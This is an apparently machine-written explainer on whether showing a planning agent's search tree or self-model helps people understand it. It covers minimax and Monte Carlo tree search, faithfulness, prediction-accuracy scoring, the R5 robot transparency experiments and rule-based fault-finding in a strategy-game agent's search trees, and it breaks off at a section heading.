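# Explaining planning agents by showing their search or self-model, and whether it helps people understand them

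## Planning agents, self-models and tests of human understanding

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Chess engines work this way, as do many robots that navigate buildings. Some agents also have a self-model, a representation of their own goals, design, abilities or future behaviour. Both interest researchers in explainable AI, who try to make automated decisions understandable to the people who use or oversee them. A planning agent's comparison of options leaves a record that designers can display, and they can also display a self-model. It is less clear whether seeing such a display helps people better predict the agent or judge its decisions, and researchers have had to test this case by case.

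Many agents do not plan. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these model-free agents with model-based ones. A model-free agent computes a value for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. A model-based agent predicts the state that each action would lead to, repeats the process from the predicted states, and so builds a tree before it chooses. Dodge and colleagues, whose trial used an agent for a strategy game, argue that the tree offers more material for explanation because people can read its actions and states. That argument applies only when the states are readable, which they are not in some planning agents.

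### Look-ahead search

A state describes the situation at one moment. In chess, it includes where the pieces stand and whose turn it is. An action leads from one state to another. The agent's world model, or transition model, predicts the next state from a state and an action. The rules of a board game make this prediction exact, while a robot has to use an approximation. A rollout is one imagined sequence of actions and predicted states. The search tree is the branching record of everything the agent considered, with the present state at its root.

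An agent can rarely follow every line of play to the end of the game. It stops at some depth, at the leaves of the tree, and uses a value function to estimate how good each state there is, for instance as a chance of winning.

Take an agent that can play A or B against an opponent who has two replies to each.

| Agent's action | Opponent's reply | Agent's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
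| A | A1 | 0.9 |
| A | A2 | 0.3 |
| B | B1 | 0.6 |
| B | B2 | 0.5 |

The opponent wants the agent to lose and will answer A with A2, so A is worth 0.3. Likewise, B is worth 0.5, so the agent plays B. This is minimax search, in which the agent picks the action whose minimum value over the opponent's replies is highest. The sequence of best moves for both sides, here B followed by B2, is called the principal variation.

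Someone who sees only the move B learns very little. The tree shows that the agent considered A, that A led to the best outcome in the tree, and that a single reply ruled it out. It also contains a forecast, B2, which the observer can check one move later.

Now suppose that the 0.3 is a mistake and the true figure is 0.7. A is then worth 0.7, and the agent should have played it. An observer who sees only the move has no reason to object, since B is a respectable choice and may even win. An observer who sees the two action values, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, would have reason to suspect that the agent underrates A, but could not tell where the error is. The tree shows the wrong value at the position after A2, and a person who knows the game can look at that position and see that the agent stands well there. Fault localisation means finding the faulty step, beyond noticing that a move was bad.

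Most errors in a tree don't lead to a wrong choice. If the 0.9 were really 0.7, or the 0.6 really 0.8, the agent would still play B, and B would still be the right move. The 0.3 could also rise to just under 0.5 without changing the choice. Someone auditing a tree therefore has to find the estimates that the choice depends on, which may be a small fraction of the total.

The record can also be incomplete. Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. If a program has already found that B is worth 0.5 and then finds that A2 limits A to at most 0.3, it skips A1. It plays the same move as full minimax would, but the tree never includes A1's value of 0.9, so people inspecting the tree can't see how attractive A might have looked.

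### Monte Carlo tree search

Trees double, or worse, with every further move, and in games such as Go even a pruned tree is hopelessly large. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by growing a lopsided tree, deep where the prospects look good and shallow elsewhere. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) divides each round of the algorithm into four phases, which the program repeats until its time or computing budget runs out:

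1. Selection: start at the root and follow the existing tree down to a part that warrants more effort.
2. Expansion: add a new state to the tree at that point.
3. Simulation: estimate the value of the new state, in the classic version by playing the game out from there, often with random moves.
4. Backpropagation: carry the result back up the path, and update the visit count and the average value of every action along it.

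AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, keeps this scheme but replaces the random play with a neural network (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses the probabilities to guide its selection of moves and the estimate instead of a play-out.

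How the selection works is clearest in the formula that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. In each state $s$ on the way down, the program takes the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

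Here $Q$ is the average value of the action so far, $P$ is the probability that the network gave it before the search, and $N$ counts visits. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried. The second term shrinks as an action is visited more.

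Suppose that after 40 simulations the program has tried A 30 times, with an average of 0.45, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.50. The network had given A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The formula scores A at 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63 and B at 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72, so the next simulation goes through B.

When the search ends, the program still has to pick a move. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering* (2020) lists several ways to do this, including choosing the action with the highest win rate or the one with the most visits. AlphaZero played the most visited move in its matches. This makes sense because a high average over three visits may be luck, whereas the search keeps returning to a move only if it continues to look good. The move the agent plays can therefore differ from the one with the best average, and a display that shows only averages would then seem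 to contradict the decision.

A bigger difference from minimax is that AlphaZero averages the estimates within a branch. In the tree above, visiting all four replies equally often would give A an average of 0.6 and B an average of 0.55, so the agent would choose A. The selection rule prevents this by also picking the opponent's moves from the opponent's point of view. Visits concentrate on A2, and once more than two-thirds of the visits to A pass through it, A's average falls below 0.5. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that, given unlimited time, the method reaches the minimax value in games of this type.

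Silver and colleagues see an advantage in averaging a neural network's evaluations over a large branch, because its stray errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest of them up to the root. If that is right, a single wrong leaf will seldom decide AlphaZero's move, and the faults worth finding are probably kinds of position that the network misjudges throughout a branch, which search cannot correct. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states the general condition that search improves play as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

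AlphaZero's search tree is too large for anyone to read in full, so any display of it can show only a part. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in chess and had a minute for each move in its match against the engine Stockfish, which comes to nearly five million positions per move.

### When the plan is not in readable form

AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, so every node of its tree stands for a position that a person could set up on a board. MuZero searches with a world model that it learns, without using the rules. The nodes of its tree are latent states, lists of numbers that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe as having "no semantics of environment state attached". MuZero is trained only to make these numbers useful for predicting rewards, values and the agent's choice of moves.

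This is still explicit planning, because a search procedure runs on a world model and a programmer can print the tree. The actions along a branch are also still readable. In chess, one could replay them on a real board, but the resulting position may not match what the latent state encodes. MuZero checks for legal moves only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game, so a branch could in principle contain illegal moves, although the network soon learns to give them little weight.

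Implicit planning is planning-like computation that a network has learned to do within its activations. It is harder to inspect because the network has no built-in search and so no search tree to display. MuZero's results give some reason to suspect that it occurs. The trained program played Atari games well even with a single simulation, using only the network's first choice, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to capture the benefits of search. This does not prove that the network plans, since learned responses that involve no planning could also produce good play. To test for planning, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict specific information, such as an intended move, from the activations.

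The Atari result is also relevant to agents that do search. When the network's first choice nearly always matches the choice after search, the search tree accurately records a computation that had little effect on the move, and the explanation for the move lies in the network.

### Self-models

A search tree describes what might happen in the world, while a self-model describes the agent itself. The term "self-model" covers several different things. For an office delivery robot, a model of its goals and beliefs would include the fact that it is taking a parcel to room 12 and that it believes the lift is working. A model of its design would list its sensors and parts and how they connect, including, for example, a camera that cannot detect glass. A model of its abilities would contain estimates of how often it succeeds at opening a heavy door or crossing a crowded lobby. A model of its expected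 behaviour would predict that it will turn left at the end of the corridor. Someone who wants to know where to stand needs the model of expected behaviour, but someone deciding whether to send the robot at all would find the estimates of its abilities more useful.

The other distinction is whether the agent uses the model to make decisions. AlphaZero does use a self-model, in a narrow sense. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the visit counts from its search, so the network learns to predict what the search will choose, and the next search uses those predictions to select which moves to explore. Changing the predictions therefore changes the moves AlphaZero plays. Designers can also build a model only to generate explanations and attach it to an agent that acts without consulting it. Editing that model would change the agent's explanations but not its behaviour.

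A model used only for explanation may be accurate, and for some purposes, such as telling a newcomer what the sensors are, it hardly matters that the agent never uses it to make decisions. But its accuracy depends on how carefully people build and update it. When an agent uses a model to make decisions, the model's errors tend to affect the agent's behaviour, where people may notice them.

### Faithfulness

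Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the computation that produced the decision. It differs from correctness, because the tree with the mistaken 0.3 is a faithful account of a bad choice. It also differs from plausibility, since a fluent story about why B was the sounder move could convince people even if it had no connection to how the agent chose it.

A search tree is a faithful explanation of an agent's move because the move follows from the numbers in the tree by a fixed rule, so anyone with the tree and the rule can reproduce it. A language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, is not guaranteed to reflect how the model reached that answer.

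The guarantee covers the tree only down to its leaves. The tree shows that a value of 0.3 for the position after A2 entered the decision, but not why the network produced that value. An observer may trace a fault to that value without learning its cause or how many other positions have the same weakness. In a program like AlphaZero, where the network supplies both the leaf values and the probabilities that guide the search, much of the decision depends on network outputs that the tree does not explain.

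Showing only part of the search also loses information. A display of only the principal variation, B and then B2, is accurate, but it omits A and therefore the whole reason the agent preferred B.

### Measuring what people understand

An explanation can be faithful to the agent without helping people understand it. It is meant to improve a person's mental model, which is their own idea of how the agent works and what they use to predict its behavior. Experimenters cannot observe mental models directly, so they use several substitutes.

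In a prediction task, people say what the agent will do next. In a fault-localisation task, they look for the wrong step in its reasoning. Experimenters also ask people to describe how the agent decides, then score the descriptions against how it actually does. Tests of reliance measure whether people accept the agent's decisions when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong; reliance is appropriate only if they do both. Ratings of how satisfied people are with an explanation, or how well they think they understand, are the easiest to collect. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, favour prediction tasks combined with interviews for studying mental models, and consider bug-finding tasks promising. They also want experimenters to evaluate the person and the machine as one working system, because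 the performance of either alone doesn't show whether an explanation was useful.

These measures can easily disagree. A strong chess player will predict many of an engine's moves by finding good moves, without knowing how the engine searches. Someone who understands the search exactly may still guess wrong when two moves are almost equally good. If an agent gets nine of ten decisions right, a person who accepts them all will agree with it every time and be right nine times, but will miss its one error. Satisfaction is the weakest guide to understanding, because people can like a tidy chart without learning anything from it.

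Even a single measure can mislead if experimenters score it badly. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) examines how to frame a prediction task. Its co-authors include Jonathan Dodge and Margaret Burnett, who both worked on AAR/AI. Experimenters usually score each prediction as right or wrong. When an agent has dozens of moves to choose from, nearly every guess is wrong, and a person who names the agent's second choice scores zero, the same as a person who names its thirtieth. Groups that differ in understanding may then get identical scores.

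Their remedy is to give partial credit based on the agent's own scores. Loss in value is the difference between the agent's estimates for the move it made and the move the person guessed. Loss in rank is how many places apart the two moves are in the agent's ranking. On one decision in their experiment, the agent scored its best two squares at 0.2118 and 0.2009, and on another at 0.2438 and 0.2011. A person who guesses the second-best square loses one rank in both cases, but about four times as much value in the second, where the agent's preference was clearer. A third measure pools a group's guesses as votes and compares the resulting order with the agent's.

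In the experiment, 86 people, none of them computer science students, watched an agent play a four-in-a-row game on a nine-by-four board. The agent's network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for each square. One group saw no explanation, and seven others saw different combinations of three charts of these estimates, plotted over time, laid out on the board, or sorted from best to worst. Nobody saw a search tree, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about measuring understanding than about showing plans. Each person predicted four moves, choosing each time among the 36 squares (the paper's methods section gives 144 actions, apparently from multiplying the 36 squares by the four in four-in-a-row).

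Ten people got the first move right, three the second and three the third. About nine in ten got the fourth right. When predictions were scored as right or wrong, there was no significant difference between the groups. When they were scored by loss in rank, there was one on the first move. People who had the on-the-board and best-to-worst charts together guessed squares that ranked on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, against 10.6 for people with no explanation (p = 0.042 across the eight groups). This is weak evidence. The difference would not be significant after correcting for testing four predictions, and the group with all three charts averaged 6.8, so extra charts did not simply make people worse. Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored an older experiment in which 124 people had predicted 14 decisions among four options, and no scoring method distinguished the groups.

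The researchers say it remains unclear whether their techniques are good enough. Partial credit rewards near misses, but it cannot separate participants who all give similar answers. On the second move, 61.6 percent of participants chose the same square, which the agent ranked near the top but did not play. Almost everyone failed this move under right-or-wrong scoring and did well under partial credit. The fourth move was easy because one square won the game immediately. Participants who saw no explanation found that square about as readily as the others, which means that they were predicting good play and didn't need to know anything about this particular agent. To test understanding of the agent itself, an experimenter has to include decisions where the agent and a sensible player would choose differently.

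Partial credit also requires an agent that scores all its options, including the ones it rejects. If a system outputs only its chosen action, people's predictions can only be marked right or wrong. A planning agent has values for the actions at the root of its tree, but Monte Carlo tree search spends few visits on moves with low estimated values, so its ranking of those moves may be little better than noise.

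## A robot that displays its plan while it acts

Some robots follow prewritten rules rather than ranking their options, so a display can show little more than which rule is currently in force. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether even this helps people, using a small tracked robot called R5 and observers with no training in how it worked.

### How R5 decides what to do

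R5 is a cheap robot built around an Arduino, a hobbyist's microcontroller. It has infrared sensors at its corners and a moving head with an ultrasonic range finder and a heat sensor. It looks for people, as a rescue robot might after a building collapses. Six drives control it. Each drive has a goal, a priority and a releaser, which is a sensor condition that must hold before the drive can act. The table lists the drives from highest priority to lowest.

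| Drive | Releaser | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | The robot is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save the battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for instance because the robot is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
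| Detect Human | The robot has moved on from the last person it found, something is ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves about and flashes coloured lights |
| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses, then turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | The robot is awake | Drives around, steering clear of obstacles |

Sleep is a special case, since its priority starts very low and climbs until the robot has slept.

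If R5 gets too close to a bucket while roaming, it backs away and turns because Emergency Avoid outranks Roam. Roam then takes over again. If the obstacle is warm, Detect Human outranks both. The flashing lights are meant to make a person move around. Movement keeps triggering the heat sensor, which confirms the detection, although a dog would also be detected as a person this way.

R5 follows what roboticists call a reactive plan, which is a list of priorities with no look-ahead, so it is not a planning agent and has no search tree. The experiments with R5 test the effect of showing people an agent's control state, meaning which goal currently determines its behavior.

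The display came from ABOD3, a program that draws a reactive plan as a tree. R5's control software reports each element of the plan as it runs, and ABOD3 lights up the matching element on the screen. Wortham and colleagues hid the lower levels, so viewers saw mainly the names of the six drives, which lit up as each drive ran. The explanation is faithful because the events that light up the labels also control the robot, but it leaves out the steps by which each drive does its work.

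### The video and the museum exhibit

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. The video included the ABOD3 display for 23 of them but not for the other 22. The researchers had matched the two groups, mainly on gender and the number of programmers.

The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor stood at the front of the pen. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others, so that it was on for 27 visitors and off for 28.

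Both groups then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy, without knowing which group it came from. The question about stopping proved ambiguous in the video experiment, so the researchers dropped it from the score, leaving a maximum of 6 points.

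| Measure | Video, no display | Video, display | Museum, no display | Museum, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

People who saw the display scored about a point and a half higher on accuracy than those who did not, in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). The standardised effect divides this difference by the typical spread of scores within a group. In the video experiment the pooled standard deviation was 1.79, so the effect was (3.39 − 1.86) / 1.79, or about 0.86. In the museum experiment it was about 0.92. Effects above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who had seen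 the display would have a nearly three in four chance of outscoring a random person who had not.

The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from roughly 0.25 to 1.5 for the video experiment and from 0.35 to 1.5 for the museum experiment, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The two experiments gave similar estimates with different people and settings, which is reassuring.

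The display also made people's scores vary more. In both experiments, the standard deviation on the seven-point scale was about 1.4 without the display and 2.1 with it. This wide spread suggests that the display helped some viewers a lot and others hardly at all.

### What the display did not fix

The average was only 3.5 out of 6, and Wortham and colleagues report that many people who saw the display still had a poor idea of the robot, including some with science or engineering degrees. One participant with such a degree thought R5 was making a 3D map and might throw something into the bucket. Another thought it was looking for certain colours. People seem to have explained the robot's behaviour using the objects in the pen and what they already believed about robots.

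In the video experiment, more people said that the robot was "thinking" when they saw the display (p = 0.050). The researchers had expected the opposite, because seeing how the robot worked should make it seem more like a machine. They suggest that viewers were surprised by how much was going on inside a robot that was only driving around. In the museum experiment, the difference was small and could easily be chance. The display did not change how intelligent people thought the robot was in either experiment.

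Self-reported understanding rose sharply in the museum but barely changed in the video experiment, even though accuracy rose by the same amount in both. If the video experiment had only asked people whether they understood what the robot was trying to do, the display would have seemed useless. People also overestimated their understanding. Without the display, 68 percent of video viewers said they understood the objective, but the group earned less than a third of the available points.

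### How much the scores prove

The main weakness is that the display showed some of the answers to the questionnaire. Someone who has seen the words "Detect Human" light up while the robot flashes its lights can explain the lights, and probably the robot's task too, without knowing how priorities and releasers work. Museum visitors could keep watching the robot while they filled in the questionnaire, so they may have copied from the screen. People who read a label do learn something about the robot, but much less than they would by understanding its decisions.

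However, viewers did not always learn what the labels showed. The "Sleep" label lit up every time R5 went still with its lights off, yet only one person in the video group with the display gave sleep as the reason for stopping. The question's ambiguous wording partly explains this. When the researchers reworded it for the museum to mention the lights going out, six people answered correctly, but that was still only about one in nine.

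The scoring was also coarse. Blank and wrong answers both earned zero, so the display could have raised the average just by making people more willing to write something. There was only one marker, so there is no way to check whether a second would have agreed, and an answer that used the display's wording could have revealed which group its author was in. The paper includes the reworded question in its analysis of the museum score but still gives the maximum as 6, when four questions worth two points each would make it 8.

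Participants didn't have to predict what R5 would do, and the questionnaire didn't test whether they understood which drive takes priority when two could act. The labels don't show this part of the plan. A prediction task could have tested it by pausing the video as a person stepped in front of the robot and having participants say what R5 would do next.

A fairer comparison would give one group the live display and another a printed list of the six drives. Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) came close to this with a different robot in *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). Their 81 participants had half an hour to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in a flat by typing commands and leading it around. Like R5's, its control system had behaviours that wait for sensor conditions and groups of behaviours ranked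 by priority. Everyone watched a video explaining the system and had a diagram of it on the screen. For about half, the diagram was live, with current sensor values and behaviours that lit up as they ran. About half of all participants also took a tutorial in which they put together the robot's behaviour themselves.

The live diagram made no significant difference to what people knew about the system afterwards, but the tutorial did (p = 0.006). On questions about how behaviours work, people with neither aid scored 35 percent, about what guessing would give with three options per question. People with only the live diagram scored 45 percent, and people with only the tutorial scored 70 percent.

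The live diagram may still have helped people use the robot. Of those who had it without the tutorial, 17 of 21 completed the task, compared with 13 of 20 who had neither aid. That difference could easily be due to chance, though Hindemith and colleagues take it as a sign that the diagram taught people something the questionnaire missed. Among people who completed the task, those with a live diagram moved out of the robot's sight less often, an average of 6.7 times compared with 9.2 (p = 0.068). Despite what it taught, the tutorial did not raise the success rate, partly because some people spent most of their half hour on it.

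These results suggest that R5's observers gained mainly from learning the names of its drives, and less from seeing them light up. The evidence is indirect, because Hindemith's participants had a task and had already received an explanation, while R5's observers had no preparation. Someone who meets an unfamiliar robot in a corridor may need little more than a few well-chosen words on a screen.

### Speech and augmented reality

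A display helps only people who are looking at it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot announce its behaviours aloud as it selected them. They report that this significantly improved understanding, by about as much as the display did, and had no significant effect on how people felt about the robot. A voice announces one behaviour at a time, so it cannot present the whole priority list at once. If listeners did about as well as viewers, the layout of the tree probably added little to the scores, which is consistent with the questionnaire not asking about priorities.

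Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, extended the work to larger online samples recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Both the display and the voice significantly improved people's accuracy, so the original result, from 100 people, is unlikely to have been due to chance. But accuracy never exceeded 59 percent in any experiment, which is about the same as the museum score of 3.52 out of 6, or 58.7 percent.

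The talking robot also made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood it. Wortham raises the possibility that talking robots could deceive us more easily than silent ones. When he put a simple bee-like cover on the robot, people described the robot more accurately, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover also drew their attention away from the display, which made the display less helpful.

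Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, moved the display to a phone. Their app, ABOD3-AR, tracks R5 through the phone's camera and shows the robot's drives beside it on the screen. Of 45 people who watched the robot, those with the app rated it as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The published statistics contain misprints, but all three differences are significant at the usual threshold when recalculated from the averages. Only the difference in liveliness would remain significant after correcting for the eleven ratings in the results. The two groups were equally likely to say that the robot was thinking, so the effect in the original video experiment has now failed to appear twice.

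The app's effect on trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen of 20 people with the app said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.038), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.08. They suggest the app reassured people by showing that R5 had no recording equipment. But one person with the app wrote that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures". The researchers didn't score these written answers, so the study cannot show whether the people who trusted R5 more also understood it better.

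Later studies have also relied on ratings. In *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots*, Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot with the robot Pepper and found tentative signs that people attribute more agency to a robot that displays its goals.

In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants instructed a robot to do household tasks such as setting a table. Unlike R5, the robot had a plan consisting of a sequence of future steps. Participants rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit the steps than when they could not (p = 0.026), and 19 of them said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. Some used the list to find where the plan departed from what they had meant, which is close to fault localisation. However, the ratings don't show how often they found the right step, or how much of the benefit came from being able to edit the plan.

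## Experts inspecting the search tree of a strategy-game agent

Lam, Lin and colleagues at Oregon State University built a planning agent that searches through readable states, then read its search trees to look for faults in its reasoning (*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, 2021; RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards). They knew of no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) still identified only a handful of approaches to explaining Monte-Carlo tree search.

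### The game and the agent

The agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game that the researchers built on the engine of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there. Each building produces one unit per wave. The units march towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet, and the players cannot control them. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

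| Unit | Price in minerals | Strong against |
|---|---|---|
| Marine | 50 | Immortals |
| Baneling | 75 | Marines |
| Immortal | 200 | Banelings |

These prices come from Dodge and colleagues, who used the same game. Each player receives 100 minerals per wave, plus 75 for every pylon, an expensive building that only raises income. Players can save minerals, so the number of purchases they can afford ranges from tens to tens of thousands. Neither player sees the other's purchases until both have chosen.

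The agent represents the game as a list of 68 numbers. Of these, 48 are troop counts, one for each combination of three unit types, two players and eight map sections. The rest are building counts, the health of the four bases, each player's pylon count, the wave number and the agent's unspent minerals. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) gives this list for a different agent that plays the same game. The list omits the exact position and health of individual units, but a person can still picture the battlefield from it.

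The agent's world model is a neural network that takes a state and both players' purchases and predicts the state 30 seconds later. It predicts only one outcome, although battles in the game are partly random. A second network estimates the probability of each way the game could end after a given purchase. The agent uses this network both as an action ranker, which sorts the possible purchases from best to worst, and as a value function, which scores a state by the best purchase available there. The agent trained for two days against a pool of its earlier versions. Lam and colleagues thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game, but they report no matches against people.

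### One decision

Before each wave, the agent searches two decisions ahead, which is one minute of game time:

1. The ranker selects the 20 most promising purchases for the agent and the 10 most promising for the opponent.
2. The world model predicts the result of every pairing, giving 20 × 10 = 200 states.
3. In each of those states, the ranker keeps five purchases for the agent and three for the opponent, and the model predicts the 15 results. This adds 200 × 15 = 3,000 states.
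4. The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning in each of the 3,000.
5. Minimax carries the estimates back to the root, and the agent makes the purchase with the highest value.

The tree for one purchase therefore contains 3,200 predicted states and more than 200,000 numbers. At five seconds per state, inspecting it would take nearly four and a half hours, and a game can have 40 such decisions. The tree is this large even after the ranker has pruned it heavily. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, the ranker can discard the best purchase and so change the agent's choice.

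At decision 20 of one game, the agent's best purchase was one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane. The opponent's strongest reply was five marine buildings in the same lane. After one more pair of purchases, the value function estimated an 88.8 percent chance of winning by destroying the opponent's top base. The fourth-ranked purchase led to a state with an estimated 84.0 percent chance of winning.

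### The tree on the screen

Users watch a replay and pause it at a decision. A chart shows the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 purchases, from best to worst. The tree first shows only the principal variation, which contains two of the 3,200 predicted states. From any state, users can open the next-best purchase or follow a branch to its end. They can also move branches next to each other to compare them.

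The program draws each state as a small map with troop counts and health bars, using the same numbers that the agent uses. For each action, it shows a separate probability for each way the game could end, such as a win in the top lane or the bottom lane. This is more useful than one overall chance of winning, because two branches with the same overall chance may depend on winning in different lanes.

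Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues later redesigned the interface for people who know the game but not AI (*Why did my AI agent lose?*, 2021). They added charts of the whole game to help people choose a decision to inspect, put the best purchase at the top with a one-sentence summary, and collapsed the others below it. The design doesn't transfer directly to other agents because its developers made the tool specifically for Tug of War, a limitation listed in XAITK's online description, *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*.

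### What the developers found

The case study by Lam and colleagues involved three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's primary designers. The five worked together for about four hours over several sessions, using 13 games that the agent had lost to other agents from its training pool. Inspecting early decisions was unproductive because nearly all purchases had the same estimated value. The team had more success with decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and with decisions where the estimates varied sharply between purchases. They chose these decisions largely by intuition.

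The clearest faults were predictions that broke the rules of the game. Damage to a base is permanent, but in one tree the agent's bottom base had almost no health at decision 39 and more at decision 40. The team suggested that the world model needed more training on weak bases, which were rare late in training because the agent usually won. Another tree had two enemy immortals in the bottom lane, although the opponent had no building that could produce them. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise these errors, even if they don't play well.

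A third fault was visible only in a comparison between branches. In two of the predicted futures, both players bought only in the top lane, so the bottom lane should have been the same in each future, but the number of marines there differed. Each state looked possible by itself, so showing only the principal variation would have hidden the error.

In another game, the search continued after a defeat. The world model predicted that the agent's bottom base would have about zero health at decision 26, which should have ended the game, but the search added a state for decision 27, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from there. Minimax then carried this chance back to the root, where a purchase that led to defeat could outrank a better one. Lam and colleagues point out that the fault may be in the program that builds the tree, which should stop when a base's predicted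 health is close to zero. If so, a programmer could fix it without retraining a network.

Errors in the value function are harder to prove, because the rules don't specify the correct chance of winning in a given state. The team found two very similar sequences of purchases that led to similar states. In one, the agent would probably win by destroying the enemy's top base, and in the other by destroying the bottom base. Tabatabai and colleagues give a starker example from the same agent, in a walkthrough with an imaginary user. Two purchases differed by a single marine building, yet one had an estimated 98.7 percent chance of winning and the other 0.5 percent. This is suspicious but doesn't prove an error, since one marine building might decide a close battle. The percentages also don't show which network is responsible. To find out, a person has to open both branches and check whether the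 predicted states differ as much as their values do.

### From one fault to a search for others

Most of these faults have a short general description, such as "base health rises", so a computer can search for other cases. The team wrote a script that checked every state of every tree from six lost games for rising base health. It found the error just before the defeat in four of the six games. Some of the predicted increases were larger than 10 percent.

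This used the tree efficiently, because one person's observation led to a check of far more states than anyone could read. However, the check does not show that the error caused the defeats. The agent may already have been losing when the error appeared, and the error may be just as common in games the agent won, for which the team reports no results.

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, developed the script into a general method. They adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software, in which a tester writes a template and a program generates thousands of test sentences from it. In the version for planning agents, a tester writes a query rule, which describes something that the agent's predictions should never, or almost never, contain. The program then searches a database of stored trees for matches. There are three classes of rule:

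- **State rules** examine a single predicted state. One such rule finds immortals on the field when no building could have produced them.
- **Transition rules** compare a predicted state with the state before it, for instance to find a base that has gained health.
- **Symmetry rules** test whether the prediction changes correctly when the two lanes or the two players swap places. The program has to run the agent's networks again for this, because the swapped states are not in the original tree.

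A bar chart shows how many states match a rule at each decision, and the tree highlights those states. The rules refer to quantities such as base health, so the method cannot test agents like MuZero that search latent states.

The developers first tried the method themselves on one lost game. The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against model-free opponents, so this was an exception. The game had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions, or about 3,570 per decision. (The paper also gives a maximum of 1,227 transitions per tree, which is incompatible with that total.)

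| What the rule looks for | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Immortals without a building to produce them | 663 | 3 decisions, with 611 matches at the last one |
| Banelings without a building to produce them | 2 | Decision 2 |
| The enemy's top base gains more than 5 health points | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the first two |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | 5 decisions |
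| An enemy base loses health with nothing to attack it | 6,311 | The first 5 decisions |

The difference between immortals and banelings may come from the world model's training data, which probably included more banelings because they are cheaper and the agent buys them more often. A developer could use this result to decide what further training the agent needs.

The totals don't separate serious errors from trivial ones. More than a quarter of the transitions broke the rule about the enemy's top base, but a gain of just over five health points was enough to break it. A base starts with 2,000, so that is an error of about a quarter of a percent. One rule in the paper's illustrations has no margin and counts a rise from 1,991 to 1,994 as a fault. A network that predicts health as a continuous number will make many such small errors. To find the serious ones, the tester has to choose a sensible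 margin or sort the flagged transitions by the size of the error.

### AI researchers writing rules

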